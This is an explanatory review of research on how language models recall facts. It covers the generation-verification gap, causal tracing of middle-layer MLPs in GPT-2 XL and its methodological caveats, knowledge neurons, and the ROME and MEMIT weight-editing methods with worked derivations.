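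Much of this change seems to come from post-training. In the overall comparison, post-trained models gave wrong answers more often than models without post-training because they avoided fewer questions. Avoidance here includes text that isn't an answer, so a small GPT-3 model that responds with something irrelevant counts as avoiding the question, although it hasn't detected that it lacks the answer. Users can still spot an irrelevant response more easily than a plausible error. Of the five tasks, only city geography and some of the science questions depend much on recalling facts.

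The title is also easy to misread, because accuracy on easy questions stagnated more than it declined. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia, who praised the work in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, nevertheless summarised it as finding that larger models become less reliable on simpler questions. Zhou and colleagues later collected similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B, but these anecdotes can't show how common such failures are.

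Whether larger models are "more often confidently wrong" depends on the denominator used to calculate the rate. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for two models, each asked 100 questions.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 38 |
| No answer | 50 | 2 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 60% | 39% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it failed to get right | 38% | 95% |

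The larger model is far more likely to guess when it doesn't know and makes more errors in total, but the answers it gives are more likely to be correct. Zhou and colleagues focused mainly on total errors. The reference test by Smith and colleagues comes closer to measuring the share of given answers that are correct, and larger models clearly did better on it. Neither result settles how size affects a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know.

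### Recognising an answer without being able to give it

A model may fail to answer "What is the capital of France?" but still correctly judge whether Paris is the capital. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this difference the generation-verification gap in *The Future of Facts*. Judging a proposed answer is easier in one respect, because the model only has to choose between yes and no instead of picking a name from its whole vocabulary.

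The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They trained eight open models on these sentences. The models had between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, with a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The researchers tested whether the models could state each fact, accept a correct statement of it and reject a false one.

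All the models learned to judge the invented facts before they could state them, and the larger ones generally learned faster. The gap between the two abilities usually closed with enough training, but it never did in Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion parameters). When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented ones collapsed. The ability to judge them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level in the larger models.

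When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version and continued training, the models, including the larger ones, stated the new answer but still accepted the old one. The new sentences did not state that the old answer was now false.

Commercial models show a similar gap on real facts. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013. When given a score to judge, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each version separately. If the two judgments are independent, the model accepts only the correct version in 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70% of cases, and only the false one in 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%. In the rest it accepts both or neither, which at least indicates that the answer is uncertain.

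The gap was wider in the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, which Davidson and colleagues describe as distilled (trained to imitate a larger model). These models rarely showed knowledge of a fact that the larger one lacked. They also kept more of the larger model's ability to accept correct statements than of its ability to reject false ones.

GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models, usually declined to state the less widely covered facts. Davidson and colleagues think this was probably a deliberate choice in post-training, and a sensible one, because the model almost never got such facts right. But it was less cautious when asked to judge a proposed answer. Someone who gets no answer about an old basketball score could suggest a number and receive a confident but unreliable verdict on it.

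## Causal tracing and the case for middle-layer MLPs

The best-known evidence about where a language model stores facts comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They hid the subject of a factual prompt from GPT-2 XL by adding noise to it, then restored one clean hidden state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. States in the middle layers at the last subject token often did, and the MLPs seemed to be responsible. Later tests support a role for these MLPs in recall, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers hide the subject. Causal tracing alone can't show that the MLPs' weights store the facts.

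### Three runs of the same prompt

In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the last subject token is "Needle". Causal tracing needs three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves every hidden state and notes the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. The model now has little information about which landmark the prompt names, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
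3. In the restored run, the subject is noisy again, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the saved clean one. The model calculates everything after that point as usual.

The noise is a separate random number for each entry of the embedding, drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the embeddings in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues ran each prompt with ten different samples of noise and averaged the results.

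Two differences in probability summarise the outcome, where o is the right answer:

total effect = P(o, clean) − P(o, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(o, restored) − P(o, corrupted)

The total effect measures how much the model loses when it can't read the subject, and the indirect effect measures how much of that loss one restored state makes good. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation:

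| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | Total effect 0.60 |
| Layer 15 at "Needle" restored | 0.40 | Indirect effect 0.30 |
| Layer 15 at "of" restored | 0.12 | Indirect effect 0.02 |
| Layer 45 at "of" restored | 0.68 | Indirect effect 0.58 |

In this example, restoring the state at "Needle" recovers half of the probability lost to the noise. Restoring the state at layer 45 recovers nearly all of it, which is unsurprising because layer 45 is the third from last in GPT-2 XL and its state is almost the model's final output. The three indirect effects add up to 0.90, more than the total effect. They overlap because later states inherit information from earlier ones, so an indirect effect can't be read as a state's share of the fact.

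With eight tokens and 48 layers, there are 384 states to restore. Repeating this for ten noise samples takes 3,840 restored runs for a single prompt.

### Results for GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, their collection of factual statements. They let GPT-2 XL continue each statement and kept those where it named the right answer before any other capitalised word. The averages come from a random sample of 1,000 of these statements, so they describe only facts that the model can complete.

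The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted runs. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Some of the remaining 8.47% probably comes from guessing, since a prompt that ends in "plays the sport of" makes a few answers likely whoever the athlete is.

| What they restored | Where | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
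| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 points |

The last figure is calculated from the average probability after restoration, 16.5%. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the model produces its answer. The strong effect at the last subject token, less than a third of the way through the layers, was new. Restoring one vector there recovered almost half of the lost probability, even though the subject's embeddings were still noisy.

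An appendix gives a lower figure for this vector. There, restoring layer 15 raised the probability to 15.0%, a gain of about 6.5 points. That 15.0% may be a copying error, because the appendix gives the same figure for the ten MLP outputs, where it matches the main results.

The MLP and attention rows aren't directly comparable with the first row, because a hidden state already includes the outputs of all earlier layers. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had a negligible effect, so the researchers restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together.

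The best group of ten MLP outputs in each prompt brought the probability back to 23.6% on average, close to the original 27.0%. But the best group was picked separately for each prompt after seeing the results, so some will have come out on top by chance. The average gain of 6.6 points at a fixed position is the safer figure.

### Severing the MLPs

These results don't show how a restored hidden state helps. Suppose restoring the clean state at "Needle" after layer 5 brings back "Seattle". The later MLPs at "Needle" may have retrieved the city, or attention may have carried the landmark's identity to the end of the prompt before the model retrieved the city. Both routes would produce the same indirect effect.

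To separate them, Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs at the subject token during the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token at the recorded values. The clean state could still affect the rest of the network through attention, but it couldn't change the MLP outputs at its own position.

With the MLPs severed in this way, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. So a clean early state seems to depend on the MLPs above it, while a clean later state already contains what the rest of the network uses. Meng and colleagues place the change in the middle layers, at around layer 18.

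A simpler explanation is that early states have more MLPs above them. When the researchers restored a state at layer 5, they held 42 later MLP outputs at their corrupted values, compared with only 17 for a state at layer 30. An early state therefore has more corruption to overcome, wherever the model retrieves the fact. The researchers also held attention outputs at their corrupted values for the same token and just as many layers, and found no similar change. This makes the simpler explanation less likely, though corrupted MLP outputs might do more damage than corrupted attention outputs for some other reason.

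### The hypothesis

From these results Meng and colleagues proposed what this field often calls the localised view of factual recall. It makes three claims about the step that retrieves a fact:

- MLP modules carry it out.
- Those modules are in a range of middle layers.
- They do it while processing the last token of the subject.

Each of these MLPs receives a vector that encodes the subject, then adds properties of that subject to the residual stream. The contributions accumulate over several layers. Attention in higher layers then copies the result to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

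At "Needle", attention can't reach the later words "is in the city of", so the output of the MLPs there can't depend on whether the prompt is about the city, the architect or the height. If the hypothesis is right, these MLPs must supply several properties at once, and a later step must select the relevant one.

Meng and colleagues further conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers, and that the order of these layers has no special role. They based this partly on earlier research in which exchanging a transformer's layers had little effect on its behaviour. Causal tracing doesn't test the conjecture, because it would show much the same broad peak over the middle layers whether each fact had its own layer or was spread thinly over all of them.

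The claim about the last subject token also has exceptions. The decisive token was "Windows" when the model predicted the developer of "Windows Media Player", and "Mitsubishi" when it predicted the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters. Its prediction of where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on "Madame". It makes sense that an earlier word mattered in the first two cases, since "Player" and "Electric" do little to identify the company. But "Madame" identifies no particular person, so the model may have been guessing a French city from a French title.

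Averaged results hide exceptions. In one low-confidence example, no group of MLP outputs within the subject mattered much, and the model seemed to guess from the word "performing" in the prompt that a musician played the piano. The hypothesis is therefore better read as a description of what usually happens than as a rule for every fact. Tracing has produced broadly similar results in other models, including GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022).

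### How strong the noise has to be

The noise is very large compared with the embedding it hides. If the embedding's entries average about zero, noise with three times their standard deviation makes the vector about √(1 + 9), or 3.2, times its normal length. The noisy vector's cosine similarity with the original is only about 0.32. The model never received such vectors in training. It rescales them before using them, which corrects their length but not their unusual direction.

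Weaker noise doesn't solve the problem. When Meng and colleagues reduced it to one standard deviation, the model still gave the right answer so often that there was little loss to reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noise even slightly below the original level can leave the model able to recover the answer. They add that researchers have largely stopped using this kind of corruption, partly because it sometimes fails to hide the subject.

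The overall pattern survives other changes to the noise. Meng and colleagues tried noise that matched the average and spread of real embeddings, and noise drawn uniformly from within three standard deviations of zero. Both had smaller effects than the original noise but were strong enough for tracing. They also corrupted the token after the subject, in case the last subject token had stood out only because it was the last noisy one. The effect became somewhat weaker but remained concentrated at the last subject token.

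These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one particular way of adding noise, but since they all use noise, they can't show whether noise itself distorts the result.

### Swapping in another subject

Another way to corrupt a prompt about the Eiffel Tower is to replace the name with that of another landmark. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts for this purpose. One pair is about the cities of the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple, and another is about the sports of Honus Wagner and Don Shula. Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, so the saved states from one line up with the token positions in the other. Both are also ordinary sentences, so they resemble the text the model was trained on.

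The researchers restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. They found the familiar peak around layer 16 when they had corrupted the subject with noise, but it was hardly noticeable when they had swapped in a different subject. Across the group sizes they tried, the highest effect was two to five times larger with noise than with a swap.

Swapping the subject and adding noise to it partly measure different things. If the Eiffel Tower is swapped for Kinkakuji Temple, the subject is still a famous building in a city, so a restored state has to supply only what distinguishes Paris from Kyoto. Noise removes information about what kind of thing the subject is, as well as which one it is. Restoring a middle-layer state after noise may therefore help partly by supplying the information that the subject is a building.

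Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the network in ways unrelated to the missing information. Their evidence comes from another task and a smaller model. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", using a few attention heads that copy the right name to the end. On normal prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the weight on the right name fell to 0.26, and the wrong name received 0.21.

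They then restored the outputs of the heads that guide this choice. This recovered the whole logit difference between the right and wrong name after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise was added, which suggests that the noise had damaged more than the information it was meant to remove.

That is a reason to be cautious about the traces of facts, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Zhang and Nanda think that noise could conceivably produce unreliable results, but they don't call the results from noise illusory. In arithmetic prompts for GPT-J, the difference was reversed for addition and subtraction, where swaps produced peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. The size of a peak therefore depends on the task as well as the method, so the 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues report for MLPs shouldn't be read as a general measure of how much these layers matter.

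### Restoring several layers at once

The same paper looked at the practice of restoring several MLPs together. At the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, restoring a single MLP produced a weak peak at layer 15 with noise. The researchers then added up the effects of neighbouring single layers and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together:

| Layers restored together | Peak compared with the sum of single layers |
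|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 times |
| 5 | 1.75 times |
| 10 | 1.59 times |

If the layers worked independently and probability rose in simple proportion, all three ratios would be 1. Several MLPs may build up an answer that none of them can produce alone. Restoring them together may also keep corrupted information from entering the residual stream between restored layers.

The first explanation would fit the hypothesis well, since Meng and colleagues propose that contributions accumulate over several layers. The second would make the peak partly a product of the method. Either way, a result for a group of ten centred on layer 17 applies to layers 13 to 22 together, so it can't identify layer 17 as the place where a fact appears.

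### Which subject token matters depends on the measure

Meng and colleagues measured changes in probability. Zhang and Nanda compared that measure with the logit difference between the right answer and the other prompt's answer. For each measure, they added up the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| How they hid the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
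|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means the last subject token had the larger effect. With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the measure, the middle tokens had more effect than the last one, which goes against the third part of the hypothesis. When measured by probability, the last token had a clearly larger effect, and the gap was wider with swapped subjects than with noise.

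So swapping subjects weakens the evidence for a peak in the middle layers but strengthens the evidence that the last subject token matters. The totals include the first few layers, where restoring an MLP in GPT-2 has a large effect whatever the task, so they are better evidence of which tokens matter than of where the model retrieves facts.

The two measures differ partly because equal increases in a logit can change a probability by very different amounts. Measuring probability can therefore make one token look decisive when several contributed.

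### Real recall and lucky guesses

A model can also complete a fact correctly without having learned it. It might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace, or because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on such shortcuts. For 365, the subject was so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

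The researchers therefore sorted prompts into four kinds:

- *Exact recall:* the model gives the right answer in several wordings, the subject is well known, and no obvious shortcut is available.
- *Shortcuts:* the model answers consistently about invented people, for example by linking a Korean-sounding name with South Korea.
- *Guesswork:* the model gives a suitable kind of answer, such as a city, but changes it when the wording changes.
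- *Ordinary text:* the prompt comes from Wikipedia, and its continuation isn't a name or a number.

They traced 1,000 prompts of each kind in GPT-2 XL, using noise as Meng and colleagues had. Only exact recall produced a clear peak for middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. For guesswork and ordinary text, the important states were in late layers at the end of the prompt. For shortcuts, no position was decisive, although the last subject token mattered more than it did for ordinary text.

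The middle-layer peak appeared where the model most probably had a fact to retrieve, but not for ordinary text, even though those prompts also begin with a subject. This is some of the best support for the hypothesis, because if adding noise to the subject were enough to produce the peak, it should have appeared for ordinary text too.

The same experiment shows that an average can hide differences between prompts. When Saynova and colleagues mixed prompts answered by exact recall, shortcuts and guesswork in nearly equal parts, the average again peaked in the middle layers. Someone who saw only that average would probably conclude that all the prompts involved the same kind of recall, though about two-thirds of them had no such peak when traced separately. The average may resemble the result for exact recall so closely because the model is more confident about those answers.

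Differences in confidence could also explain some of the contrast between the four kinds. Saynova and colleagues scaled each effect by the probability lost to noise, but their results still depended on whether they chose answers with high or low probabilities. Their collection of exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL also covers only 191 facts in 1,322 wordings. They reached the same conclusions with Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, so their findings are less likely to be an accident of those 191 facts.

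Individual traces also differed by kind of prompt, though less reliably than the averages. For GPT-2 XL, a small neural network given only the effects at three token positions identified the kind of prompt correctly 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Recalling a fact and finishing a phrase

Some correct completions need no knowledge of what the words mean. GPT-2 XL can continue ".co." with "uk" because that string appeared very often in its training data. An informal study of this model used about 40 prompts to compare such phrases with facts. Its author added noise to one token, such as the last token of the subject, and restored hidden states layer by layer.

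In the early layers, restoring the state at the noisy token helped most. Beyond a certain layer this stopped working, and restoring the state at the last token of the prompt helped instead. The layers where this changes indicate when attention carries the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised string | ".co." continued with "uk" | About 7 to 13 |
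| Memorised English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free" continued with "encyclopedia" | About 15 to 22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" continued with "Cardiff" | About 25 to 35 |

The range for facts agrees with the attention peak that Meng and colleagues found at around layer 32. It is also late enough for the middle-layer MLPs to process the subject before attention passes on the result. For a memorised string, attention can apparently pass on the necessary information much earlier, perhaps because the identity of the previous token is enough.

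These layer ranges are rough because they come from only about 40 prompts in three groups. The phrases were also easier for the model than the facts, and the facts usually had more words between the noisy token and the end. The author varied that distance in a few prompts and found little effect, but couldn't rule out that easy answers arrive earlier. The noise was about five times stronger than in the original experiments. Halving or doubling it made little difference, but at the original strength, some prompts gave quite different results.

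The comparison shows when information moves but can't identify the part of the network that produced it. It also suggests that tests of factual recall should leave out stock phrases, because a prompt that often appears word for word in the training text may follow the earlier route.

### What a restored state says about storage

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the limits of restoration with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer then responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize".

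An experimenter could now replace both words with random ones and restore one part at a time. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize". Restoring the attention head's output does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". The experimenter might conclude that only the neuron matters, although the answer also depends on the head. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean output already includes the result of everything that came before it.

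Similarly, the clean state at "Needle" after layer 15 includes information that attention brought in from "Space", the previous token, and the outputs of 16 MLPs. Restoring the state shows that it contains enough information for the rest of the network to produce "Seattle" more often, but not which layer supplied that information. If a model retrieved the city at layer 5 and kept it in the residual stream, restoring layer 15 would work just as well.

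The peak could also fall between the early and late layers without a special store of facts there. Very early states at "Needle" may lack the information in "Space", and by the very late ones, attention has already carried the corrupted version to the end of the prompt. The severed-MLP test is therefore stronger evidence than the peak itself. It indicates that MLPs between the early and later layers change the subject's vector in a way that affects the answer.

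A successful restoration also doesn't show that the model needs the restored state, since other routes may be equally sufficient, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. Disabling a component tests more directly whether the model needs it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling MLPs points to the same early-to-middle layers at the last subject token, including in some models that generate text differently.

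Even an MLP that the model needs may not store the fact in its weights, because its output also depends on the vector it receives. If an earlier attention layer had already retrieved "Seattle" in some form, the MLP might only strengthen it or convert it into something later layers can use. Restoring or disabling the MLP would still change the answer.

Showing that an MLP stores the fact would require evidence that the city is absent from the MLP's input and present in its output, or that changing the MLP's weights changes this fact without changing others. Meng and colleagues tried the second approach with ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP. However, the layers that causal tracing identifies are not necessarily the best ones to edit.

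## Writing a fact into MLP weights and what a successful edit proves

Meng and colleagues could change GPT-2 XL's answer about one subject by editing a single weight matrix. The new answer usually held when the prompt was reworded, and they took this as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store facts. However, edits also work in layers where causal tracing gives little evidence of the fact, and they work for facts that the model apparently didn't know. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can store a fact, but not that the fact was there before the edit.

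### Keys, values and knowledge neurons

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading an MLP as a memory. Each intermediate value in the MLP, or neuron, has its own row of weights in W_fc and its own column in W_proj. The row is the neuron's key, k(i), and the column is its value, v(i). Leaving out constants, the MLP's output for an input x is

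m = Σ σ( x · k(i) ) v(i)

When the MLP's input x points in a similar direction to a neuron's key, the neuron switches on and adds its value to the residual stream. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 of these key-value pairs.

The formula only restates what an MLP computes. The conjecture is that each key matches a pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next. These patterns can be shallow, such as a period of time ending in the letter "a", and matching one is very different from storing a fact about the Space Needle. Researchers still describe the MLP this way, although *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the description as one interpretation among others.

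Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the stronger claim that a few specific neurons express a given fact. They worked with fill-in-the-blank prompts and scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the right answer:

score = w ∫ P′(γw) dγ, with γ going from 0 to 1

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, and P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is x. Since only this neuron changes, the integral equals P(w) − P(0), the drop in that probability when the neuron is off. If the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.25, the score is 0.15.

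The researchers then switched off the selected neurons, and the right answer became less likely. The method partly guaranteed this drop, because the score used to select the neurons already measures it. The small effect on other answers is more informative.

The small number of neurons per fact is also partly a result of the procedure. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, followed the same method. They kept neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum on at least 70% of the prompts, then raised or lowered the 70% threshold until between two and five neurons remained. Without that adjustment, the average number of neurons ranged from 0.17 to 10.5 across six types of fact.

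Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* that different groups of neurons in multilingual models can also store the same fact. *Knowledge Localization* likewise argues that tying each fact to a few neurons is too rigid and leaves out the role of attention.

### Deriving the ROME update

ROME treats the whole matrix W_proj as one memory, rather than treating each neuron as a separate memory. The key k is the full set of intermediate activations that a subject produces (6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL), and the value v is the MLP's output (1,600 numbers). Nichani and colleagues analysed the same kind of associative memory.

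Let the columns of K be the keys already in memory and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that training has made the matrix W fit these pairs as closely as possible, in the sense of minimising ‖WK − V‖². It follows that

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix W′ must return the new value exactly and otherwise disturb the old pairs as little as possible:

minimise ½‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

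The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add a Lagrange multiplier for each of its entries. With the multipliers collected in a vector Λ, setting the derivative to zero gives

W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W, and writing C for K Kᵀ, leaves

(W′ − W) C = Λ kᵀ

C is symmetric, so multiplying by its inverse gives the update:

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition W′k = v then determines Λ:

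Λ = (v − Wk) / ( (C⁻¹k)ᵀ k )

The numerator is the difference between the value the edit should produce and the value the layer produces now. The change to W is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column vector times one row vector, which gives the method its name. The C⁻¹ factor reduces the change along directions that many other keys share. The keys a model stored during training can't be observed directly, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

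### An example with two-number vectors

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and the numbers in a value are the scores for "Seattle" and "Paris". The memory holds four landmarks in Seattle, all with the key (1, 0), and one landmark in Paris with the key (0, 1). W is the identity matrix, so each key returns the right city. Adding up kkᵀ over the five landmarks gives a matrix C with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

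The Space Needle has the key (2, 1). W returns (2, 1), so "Seattle" wins. To move the landmark to Paris, the edit asks for v = (1, 2):

1. C⁻¹k = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1).
2. (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2.
3. v − Wk = (−1, 1), so Λ = (−0.5, 0.5).
4. Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has the rows (−0.25, −0.5) and (0.25, 0.5).
5. W′ has the rows (0.75, −0.5) and (0.25, 1.5).

| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
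| Space Needle | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Four Seattle landmarks | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Paris landmark | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1.5) |

The edit changes the value of every old landmark, but each still maps to the same city. The Seattle landmarks move half as far as the Paris one because there are four of them, which gives them more weight in C. Without C, the Seattle landmarks would end up at (0.6, 0.4), much closer to a wrong answer, and the total squared error over the five old landmarks would be 1.36 instead of 1.

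### Choosing the key and the value

A subject's key depends on the words before the subject's name, so Meng and colleagues had the model generate 50 short random texts, put the name after each, and averaged the intermediate values at the name's last token.

The value is harder to find than the key because nobody knows in advance which vector encodes "is in Paris". The researchers replaced the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector, then adjusted that vector by gradient descent until the model predicted the new answer. A second term in the search penalised changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model would still describe the landmark as a tower after the edit. The weights stayed fixed during this search and changed only when the researchers put the finished key-value pair into the formula.

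The search accepts any vector that makes the rest of the network produce the new answer, even if the model doesn't normally use such a vector or this layer doesn't normally supply it.

### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues used ROME to make 10,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL with facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. Accuracy on the edited statements rose from 22.2% to 99.8%. ROME also did well on paraphrases, but not as well as two editing methods trained specifically on zsRE, which scored 90.0% and 99.3%. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. This is not very reassuring, because those facts covered a huge range of topics and an edit is more likely to damage facts about similar subjects.

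CounterFact tests for such damage. Each edit replaces a true answer with a false one, and the test then checks whether the model still gives the true answer for similar subjects that share it. The table shows results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning here means ordinary further training of one layer, and MEND trains a second network to propose the weight changes.

| Method | New answer preferred, same wording | New answer preferred, paraphrase | True answer preferred, similar subjects |
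|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. But the scores compare only the new answer with the true one, and they don't show how much weaker the edit's effect was in paraphrases. After an edit, the new answer was on average 97.9 percentage points more likely than the true one in the original wording, but only 62.7 points more likely in a paraphrase.

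The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The edit did not change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. Fifteen volunteers compared texts generated after ROME edits with texts generated after fine-tuning with limited weight changes. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

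Meng and colleagues then repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and they generalized best to paraphrases around layer 18. Causal tracing had identified the same token and much the same layers, so the two methods seemed to support each other.

### Many edits at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. When applied repeatedly to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it worked well for 10 edits but was getting worse by 32. After 10,000 edits, it scored about 50% on all three CounterFact measures, no better than choosing between the two answers at random.

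*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, which writes many facts together. For one layer, the change is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ ( C + K₁K₁ᵀ )⁻¹

K₁ contains the new keys, and R contains the gaps between the new values and what the layer returns now. MEMIT computes the best compromise between new facts and old ones, so the new values don't have to come out exactly. In the example above, it would move the Space Needle only two-thirds of the way, from (2, 1) to about (1.33, 1.67). "Paris" would still score highest, and the other landmarks would move less.

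MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the hidden state that each subject should have after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current state and that target, measures the gap again, edits layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 closes the rest.

After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases with the original wording and 88.6% with paraphrases. For similar subjects, the true answer remained more probable in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edits. Despite this damage to similar facts, MEMIT scored far better than ROME with this many edits. With small numbers of edits, ROME's changes carried over better to paraphrases but did slightly more damage to similar facts.

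### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts, while *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact.

They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Although ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, many of the facts had their largest tracing effect elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers edited each fact at layer 6 and at eight other layers, from 1 to 28. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

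rewrite score = ( P(new answer, after) − P(new answer, before) ) / ( 1 − P(new answer, before) )

An edit that raises the new answer's probability from 2% to 99% scores 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits tended to work very slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

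Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in editing success each factor explains:

| Factor | Rewrite score | Score on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% | 27.9% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Both | 94.8% | 30.3% |

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of this variance must come from ROME's failure at layer 28, the last one tested. ROME averaged above 96% at every other tested layer, which left little for tracing to predict. The paraphrase scores are a fairer test because neither factor comes close to explaining them fully, but tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points.

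Editing in a false answer might be the wrong task for this comparison, so Hase and colleagues tried four others. They also tested MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers, as well as ROME. The table uses one of their facts, that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. The choice of layer explains some of the variance in rewrite score, and the last column gives the largest additional share that tracing explained with any of the four methods.

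| Task | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer (ROME) | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | 29.4% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0% | 1.1 points |
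| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" although noise hides the subject | 42.2% | 3.2 points |

Tracing was almost no help in erasing facts, where knowing a fact's location should be especially useful. It helped most with fact forcing, which closely resembles tracing but has little practical use.

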